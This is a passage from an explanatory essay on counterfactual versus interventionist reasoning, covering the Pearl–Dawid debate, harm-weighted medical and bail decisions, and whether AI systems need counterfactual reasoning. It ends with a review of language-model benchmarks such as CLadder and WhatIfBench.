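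Once the doctor knows what a man would choose, the weight on harm no longer matters, because the drug harms none of the men who would take it and benefits none of the men who would avoid it. If she can't find out, perhaps because he is unconscious, the two approaches still disagree. Under ordinary decision theory she should then give the drug, since 49% is better than 21%, but with a weight of three on harm she still should not.

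Dawid and Senn doubt the assumptions behind all these calculations. The trial and the survey must cover the same population, people's preferences must be stable, and the patient must resemble the people in the studies. Suppose the trial had recruited severely ill men, while the survey covered milder cases, 70% of whom would survive with or without the drug. The data could then be the same even if the drug harmed nobody, but the formula would still imply that it kills 21% of men.

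Preferences could also change. In Mueller and Pearl's story, rumours of unexpected deaths may have led some people to avoid the drug. If doctors announced that men who chose the drug did well, more men would choose it, including some whom it would kill. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that trials select patients by strict health criteria and that taking part can affect how patients respond. They say researchers need more elaborate methods to combine the data in such cases.

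### Detecting harm and deciding how much it matters

In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) compare two definitions of harm. A treatment causes counterfactual harm if it kills some people who would otherwise have survived, even if we can't tell who they are. It causes interventionist harm if it raises the death rate in a group we can identify. They warn that more people will generally die under a policy based on the counterfactual approach. This is because the interventionist approach chooses whichever policy keeps the most people alive.

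Mueller and Pearl replied in a commentary that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". They gave the drug's effect on men as an example of harm that only their approach would detect. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, objected that Mueller and Pearl had used the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. When Sarvet and Stensrud used it in the ordinary analysis too, they found that the drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it.

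They also prove a general result for combining a trial with a survey of the same population. The data show that a drug kills some people who would otherwise have survived exactly when they show that it raises the death rate among those who would take it or among those who would avoid it. Within each group, we know how many people would die with the drug and how many without it. If more would die with it, the drug must kill at least the difference. Otherwise, the data are consistent with it killing nobody in that group. Among men, the drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points in a group that makes up 30% of them, which gives Mueller and Pearl's 21%.

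Counterfactuals are therefore unnecessary for detecting harm that the data prove, but a patient may also worry about harm that the data don't rule out. A doctor who weighs harm three times as heavily as benefit should withhold the drug if it harms more than 14% of patients, but she can't determine from the trial alone whether it does. If she assumes the worst, she will withhold it from everyone, including the women, even though it harms none of them.

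Even with both kinds of data, researchers can rarely calculate the exact probability of harm. Building on Dawid and Senn's work, Sarvet and Stensrud show that the data determine this probability only if each group has at least one option under which everyone would survive or everyone would die. In any such group, the drug either harms nobody or benefits nobody. So whenever the probability of harm is known exactly, the weight given to harm does not affect the decision if doctors first ask patients what they would choose.

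### A safer gun that the weights reject

In 2025 Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil tried giving extra weight to harm in a game of Russian roulette. Mikhaeil (2026), in *The Application Matters*, describes a player who may switch from a six-chamber gun to a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. Switching lowers his chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

If his outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching saves him with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills him with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a life saved counts as +1 and a death caused by switching counts as −2, switching has an expected score of 6/42 − 10/42 = −4/42, so he should keep the deadlier gun. With the same weights, he should also keep the seven-chamber gun if he had started with it.

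The recommendation also depends on the independence assumption, which no number of games could test. If instead every player who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also die with the six-chamber gun, switching saves 1/42 of players and kills nobody, so the same weights favour switching. Two advisers who agree on the odds and the weights can therefore recommend different guns, the kind of disagreement Dawid objected to in 2000.

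Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that weights can be reasonable elsewhere even if they are unreasonable in roulette. In a passage Mikhaeil quotes, their example is a doctor who prefers standard care in order to "do no harm". Mikhaeil answers that the maxim "first, do no harm" isn't in the Hippocratic Oath, and that a doctor who followed it literally could prescribe only inert remedies. He reads the older Hippocratic advice, "to help, or at least to do no harm", as a commitment to each patient rather than a formula for choosing treatments. He thinks the patient's values should determine how to weigh risks and benefits. A patient who mainly wants to live would choose the treatment with the better odds of survival, so extra weight on harm may reflect the doctor's conscience more than the patient's interests.

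By August 2026 Koch and colleagues were using the example of a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. With the roulette odds, 5/6 of defendants avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 if the judge imposes bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge who thinks it worse to cause a rearrest than to fail to prevent one may therefore choose release. But she could reach the same decision without counterfactuals by counting bail itself as a burden. On balance, bail prevents only one rearrest for every 42 defendants, and she may think that too few to justify imposing it on all 42. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary utility can favour the option with the worse odds if it assigns a large enough burden to the other option.

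### Consistency and values

Gelman and Mikhaeil also claimed that counterfactual utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. The axioms require that a person can compare any two gambles and has no circular preferences. Her preference between two gambles must not reverse when both are mixed with the same third gamble, or when the probabilities change by a small enough amount. Anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

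Koch and colleagues apply this theorem to outcomes that include what would have happened otherwise. They count "she survived but would have died untreated" and "she survived and would have survived anyway" as different outcomes, so a person can value them differently and still satisfy every axiom. Adding an axiom that unrealised outcomes don't matter gives back the ordinary utilities that Dawid uses. Whether to accept this extra axiom is a choice of values that the theorem doesn't settle, and a person who rejects it can prefer the deadlier gun without being inconsistent.

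People sometimes choose as if unrealised outcomes matter. In one well-known experiment, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No ordinary utility for money can explain both choices, because $3,000 would have to be worth both more and less than 80% of the value of $4,000. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret can explain them, although this doesn't show that people choose well.

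Even a person who satisfies the axioms on these fuller descriptions can make circular choices between treatments. Suppose treatment A gives a health score of 2, 4 or 9, B gives 1, 6 or 8, and C gives 3, 5 or 7, with each treatment's three scores equally likely and the scores independent across treatments. A patient who always prefers whichever of two treatments is more likely to give the better score will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because in each pair the chosen treatment has a 5/9 probability of giving the better score.

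Amit Sawant and Stensrud had raised this kind of objection. Koch and colleagues answer that the patient's preferences aren't circular when the options are described more fully, because having A when the alternative was B differs from having A when the alternative was C. This is logically sound, but if she pays a small fee for each swap, she could still end up with her original treatment and less money. She can avoid this by scoring all three treatments together, though her preference between A and B may then depend on C.

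Koch and Imai proved in 2025 that trials can always determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome. In a choice between two treatments, every utility of this kind gives the same recommendation as some ordinary utility. If harm has weight w, the value of treating a patient rather than leaving her untreated is Y(1) − wY(0) + (w − 1)Y(1)Y(0). Unless w is 1, the last term depends on both of her potential outcomes, so a utility that gives extra weight to harm can't be written as a sum of that kind.

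For two treatments, then, a counterfactual utility either gives advice that an ordinary utility could have given or relies on a relationship that trials may not determine. With three or more treatments, neither has to be true. A patient choosing between A and B might regret choosing A if C would have cured her, and a trial of C can show how likely that is. No ordinary utility can always reproduce her choices, because her preference between A and B depends on how well C works. *Counterfactual harm* notes that Dawid and Senn, and Sarvet and Stensrud, considered only two treatments, so their results don't settle such cases.

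## Whether human-level AI needs counterfactual reasoning

Most of the treatment decisions in the last section required only a forecast of how patients would fare under each option. An AI system that made such decisions would need to know the effects of its actions. If Dawid is right, it wouldn't need counterfactuals for this, because his way of representing those effects doesn't use them.

### Adding a regime indicator to a graph

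Dawid uses a variable F, called a regime indicator, to record how a patient's treatment was decided. F is 1 if somebody intervenes to give the patient the treatment, 0 if somebody intervenes to withhold it, and idle if nobody intervenes and the patient or her doctor chooses as usual. F has no probability distribution, because it only marks which of these situations we are considering.

The simplest graph is F → T → Y. It has no arrow from F to Y, so once we know which treatment a patient had, her chances don't depend on whether somebody imposed it. A doctor could then use ordinary medical records to predict the outcome of prescribing the treatment. But this assumption can easily be wrong. In Mueller and Pearl's invented example, 49% of women survived when a trial gave them the drug, compared with 27% of the women who chose it. A two-variable graph of that drug would need an arrow from F to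 Y, and a doctor who relied on the records would underestimate women's chances of surviving if prescribed the drug.

The indicator also distinguishes causes from effects. If T is a barometer reading and Y is the air pressure, the graphs T → Y and T ← Y fit the records equally well, since each allows any association between the two. Once we add F, the first graph becomes F → T → Y, which allows pushing the needle down to change the air pressure. The second becomes F → T ← Y, which implies that the air pressure has the same distribution whatever anyone does to the needle.

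Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, accepted that this device gives Dawid everything on the second rung of the ladder of causation, which covers the effects of actions. He objected that it excludes the third rung, and with it the probability of causation, Mueller and Pearl's approach to personalised decisions, and much of the study of how causes work through intermediate steps. Pearl had used a similar variable in 1993 but soon dropped it because he thought an ordinary causal graph already contained the information.

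Pearl also argued that Dawid's notation doesn't match how people store causal knowledge. After 37 years of using it, he still can't be sure from a list of Dawid's independence statements that he hasn't left out a symbol. He has no such trouble with a graph, where he can see at a glance that roosters don't cause the sunrise. He concludes that people probably remember "who listens to whom", meaning which variables respond directly to which others. This kind of knowledge also covers causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's pull on the tides.

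Dawid replied that they agreed more than Pearl realised. Pearl's arrows have a causal meaning only because he assumes that a variable depends on its direct causes in the same way whether those causes arose naturally or somebody set them. Regime indicators express this assumption, so Dawid sees Pearl's graphs as his own with the indicators left out. He prefers to draw the indicators so that people examine the assumption, but only where an intervention makes sense. For the moon and the tides, he suggests looking for relationships that hold across many settings, such as Newton's laws.

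Pearl and Dawid remain divided over the third rung of Pearl's ladder, counterfactuals. Dawid wrote that structural causal models suffer from "unresolvable ambiguities" when used for counterfactuals. One is what to hold fixed in an imagined world, a question he and Musio had also raised. The dispute over the second rung, intervention, is largely about notation. An AI system could plan with either kind of graph, and it wouldn't have to store its knowledge the way people do.

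### Why Pearl wants machines on the third rung

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", meaning systems that find patterns in data without representing what produced the data. He compared their learning to natural selection, which took millions of years to give eagles their eyesight. Humans built eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand years, which he attributed to their ability to imagine changes to their environment. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) called an understanding of cause and effect "necessary (though not sufficient)" for human-level intelligence.

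Much of this argument requires only the second rung of Pearl's ladder, reasoning about interventions. One of his examples, predicting what would happen if we banned cigarettes, concerns the effect of an action. His case for the third rung, counterfactual reasoning, depends on explanation, blame and regret.

The probability of causation is the chance that an explanation such as "the aspirin stopped my headache" is correct, and it belongs on the third rung. Blame is similar, since under the civil law test that Pearl cites, a defendant is responsible for an injury if it probably wouldn't have occurred but for the defendant's action. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview by Mackenzie (2023), Pearl predicted that human-level AI would also have regret, implemented with "counterfactual logic". A machine with regret would compare the result of its action with what would have happened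 if it had acted differently.

I don't think a machine needs third-rung reasoning, such as regret, to learn from its mistakes. A chess program that loses after a certain move can lower its forecast of how well that move will work in similar positions. Pearl puts such programs at "level one and three-fourths" because they can't work out the effect of a move they haven't tried or of two actions combined. A better model of interventions would let them do both.

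Pearl gives a harder example in The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, an interview about his career and AI. A man of 80 smokes five packs a day and is still alert, and we ask how he would be if he had never smoked. His good health is evidence about his metabolism that nobody had when he started smoking. But a doctor deciding how to treat him now can use this evidence like any other fact about him, and she still only has to forecast how he will respond. She needs a counterfactual only if she wants to know what smoking has already done to him. So Pearl has a stronger case that the third rung is needed for assigning blame and explaining single events than for learning.

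### What experiments leave undecided

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an extreme version of the last section's example of two drugs with the same average effect. In a trial, half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without treatment in the second.

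This example illustrates their causal hierarchy theorem. They say a higher rung "collapses" into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on all questions on the lower rung also agrees with it on all questions on the higher rung. If the third rung collapsed into the second, experiments could answer every counterfactual question. The theorem shows that collapse almost never happens. If we drew the true model at random from any smooth distribution over structural causal models, the probability of a collapse would be zero.

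To see why, suppose a trial population includes some patients who would recover with or without treatment and some who would not recover either way. We can replace a few of each, in equal numbers, with patients whom the treatment benefits and patients whom it harms. The recovery rates in both arms stay the same, but the probability of harm goes up. We could also make the opposite replacement. At least one of these replacements is possible unless everybody or nobody recovers in one of the arms, which is the same exception that Sarvet and Stensrud found for the probability of harm. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general result by making a similar small change to a model's background states.

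The exceptions may be more common in practice than "probability zero" suggests, because people build many things to behave predictably. If a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, we can say with confidence that it would be dark if nobody had flipped the switch. The theorem also allows partial answers, such as the range of 57% to 100% for the probability of causation in the earlier trial. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible. Researchers can still reach a higher rung by combining data with assumptions about how the system works.

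Pearl sees this gap as a reason to give machines causal models, because machines can't answer their questions from data alone. Dawid drew the opposite lesson from it in 2000, when he invoked Jeffreys's Law against conclusions that no observation could settle. The theorem doesn't show which of them is right, because it assumes that a structural causal model describes the world. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that Dawid doubts whether the third rung is meaningful.

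### Three claims about an intelligent machine

The claim that human-level AI needs counterfactuals could mean that an intelligent system must answer what-if questions, that it must contain an explicit structural model, or that its answers are facts that data could settle. Dawid's reply to Pearl doesn't discuss AI, but his criticism applies mainly to the third reading.

An intelligent system almost certainly must answer what-if questions. In Dawid's own method, the analyst considers what would happen under each available action. Dawid also accepts that counterfactuals are relevant when a court asks what caused an illness. A machine that could do everything a lawyer or doctor does would have to deal with such questions.

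Pearl's best argument for an internal model, which he gives in the Peterman interview, is that a machine couldn't answer causal questions just by storing the answers, because the number of questions grows too fast. With ten yes-or-no variables, for example, an experimenter can leave each one alone, force it to "yes" or force it to "no", which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible set-ups. To predict the results of all of them, a machine would need a compact way to work them out. Dawid's graphs are compact too, so the argument supports some kind of causal model but doesn't show that it must be a structural one with hidden background terms.

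Whether the answers to counterfactual questions are facts depends on the case. Pearl often uses the example of a firing squad in which a captain gives a signal, two soldiers shoot and the prisoner dies. If both soldiers always obey the signal and either shot is enough to kill, the prisoner would still have died if one soldier had held his fire. This is certain because the example specifies how everything works. Nobody knows as much about a patient who took a drug, and a more intelligent machine with only the trial results would still not know how she would have fared without it.

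*Counterfactual harm*, a 2022 paper by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, argues that AI agents need counterfactuals to be safe. It uses causal models to define harm in terms of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The paper shows that any definition based only on what actually happened will miss some harmful actions. It also shows that standard machine learning algorithms that can't reason counterfactually are guaranteed to adopt harmful policies after certain changes in their environment. In a test based on data from a randomised trial, the counterfactual method chose drug doses that were significantly less harmful than the standard method's and just as effective.

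But these results rely on the paper's definition of harm. Someone who judges a policy by how many people survive would not fault an agent just for failing to minimise counterfactual harm. An agent that recommends the safer gun in Russian roulette doesn't lack intelligence, even if switching guns will kill some players who would otherwise have lived. The trial also can't show how the same patient would respond to different doses, so the estimates of harm from the drug doses rely on an assumption about this.

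### Learning causes from text

*The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, placed AI on the first rung of the ladder of causation. By 2023 Pearl had changed his mind. He told Mackenzie that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had assumed that machines would learn from observations, and had not considered that their training text might contain causal information.

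Pearl tried the firing-squad question on ChatGPT. After some prompting, it explained that the prisoner would still be dead because the other soldier would have shot him, and Pearl gave the answer an A+. But he thought ChatGPT had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. Zečević made a related conjecture in *Causal Parrots*, that language models answer causal questions correctly by reciting causal facts from their training text.

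In the Peterman interview, Pearl explains why language models don't contradict the ladder. They learn from texts by doctors and other authors who have already interpreted the data. To test a model's own ability, he would give it raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments and ask what it had learned. He doubts that language models could pass without access to articles on the internet. Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, discussed with Pearl why language models won't lead to human-level AI. In the Peterman interview, however, Pearl said he saw no obstacle to reaching human-level AI by combining language models' abilities with causal reasoning. When the interviewer suggested that robots could run experiments and feed the results to a language model, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what is missing.

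I think Pearl is right that text changes the argument, but more for some questions than for others. Medical articles report trial results, so a model can learn a drug's average effect from them. But when a doctor writes that aspirin cured someone's headache, she is partly relying on an assumption, and a model that learns from her will pick it up too. More text of this kind can't distinguish a treatment that does nothing from one that saves half its patients and kills the other half.

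Pearl's explanation also makes his 2018 claim harder to test. If a language model reached human-level intelligence, he could say it was not "model-blind", because it learned from people who had causal models. His proposed test with raw data would avoid this problem.

### Testing language models on counterfactuals

CLadder, one of the most widely used tests of causal reasoning in language models, generates yes-or-no questions on all three rungs. Each question describes a causal graph, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and found that recent reasoning models regularly score over 90%.

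They also found that a system can score almost as well without any causal reasoning. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, reached 87% using superficial features of the questions. Many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Four open models that had probably never seen CLadder initially scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. Newer commercial models may have learned the same patterns, because copies of the CLadder data are widespread online.

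Clarke and colleagues then removed the description of the causal graph, the background conditions, or both. This should have made the questions impossible to answer by formal causal reasoning, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that do well on CLadder, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance on CounterBench, a test with similar wording. GPT-5.6 Sol had to give one-word answers, however, which may have understated its ability. A high score on CLadder is therefore poor evidence that a model can reason about causes, though these results don't prove that the models can't.

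Other researchers have tested less artificial questions. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced *WhatIfBench*, a set of 220 open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into causal steps and checks whether the text supports them. It also grades the answer on criteria such as sticking to the premise and covering the important mechanisms. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6%, and GLM-5.1 lowest, at 52.0%. Common faults included leaving out causal steps and drifting back to the real world.

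Nobody knows what a world without smartphones would have been like, so Wang and colleagues grade the explanation and accept many different outcomes. Their results therefore measure how well models construct what-if explanations, but a model could get full marks for a history that would never have happened.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) instead uses 40 cases from policy research, where published studies supply the correct answers. Models can use their causal knowledge in these cases, but they fail when the evidence goes against intuition. Policy studies usually estimate average effects, so many of the answers probably belong on the second rung, even when the questions sound counterfactual.

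Language models can answer some what-if questions without a hand-built structural model. We can't tell from their answers alone whether they formed such a model during training. Pearl's inoculation problem is a better test, because a system with a general causal model should be able to apply that model to an unfamiliar problem with the same structure. The drop in scores from CLadder to CounterBench suggests that a high score on one test doesn't yet guarantee that ability.

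None of these tests checks whether a model recognises when a counterfactual question has no single answer. A test could give a model the results of an ordinary trial and ask how likely the treatment is to have cured a particular patient. The correct answer is usually a range, and a model that gave a single number would need to state the assumption behind it. Pearl's design for a causal inference engine includes such a check. If the data and assumptions don't determine the answer, the engine should declare the question "non-identifiable" and "exit with FAILURE".
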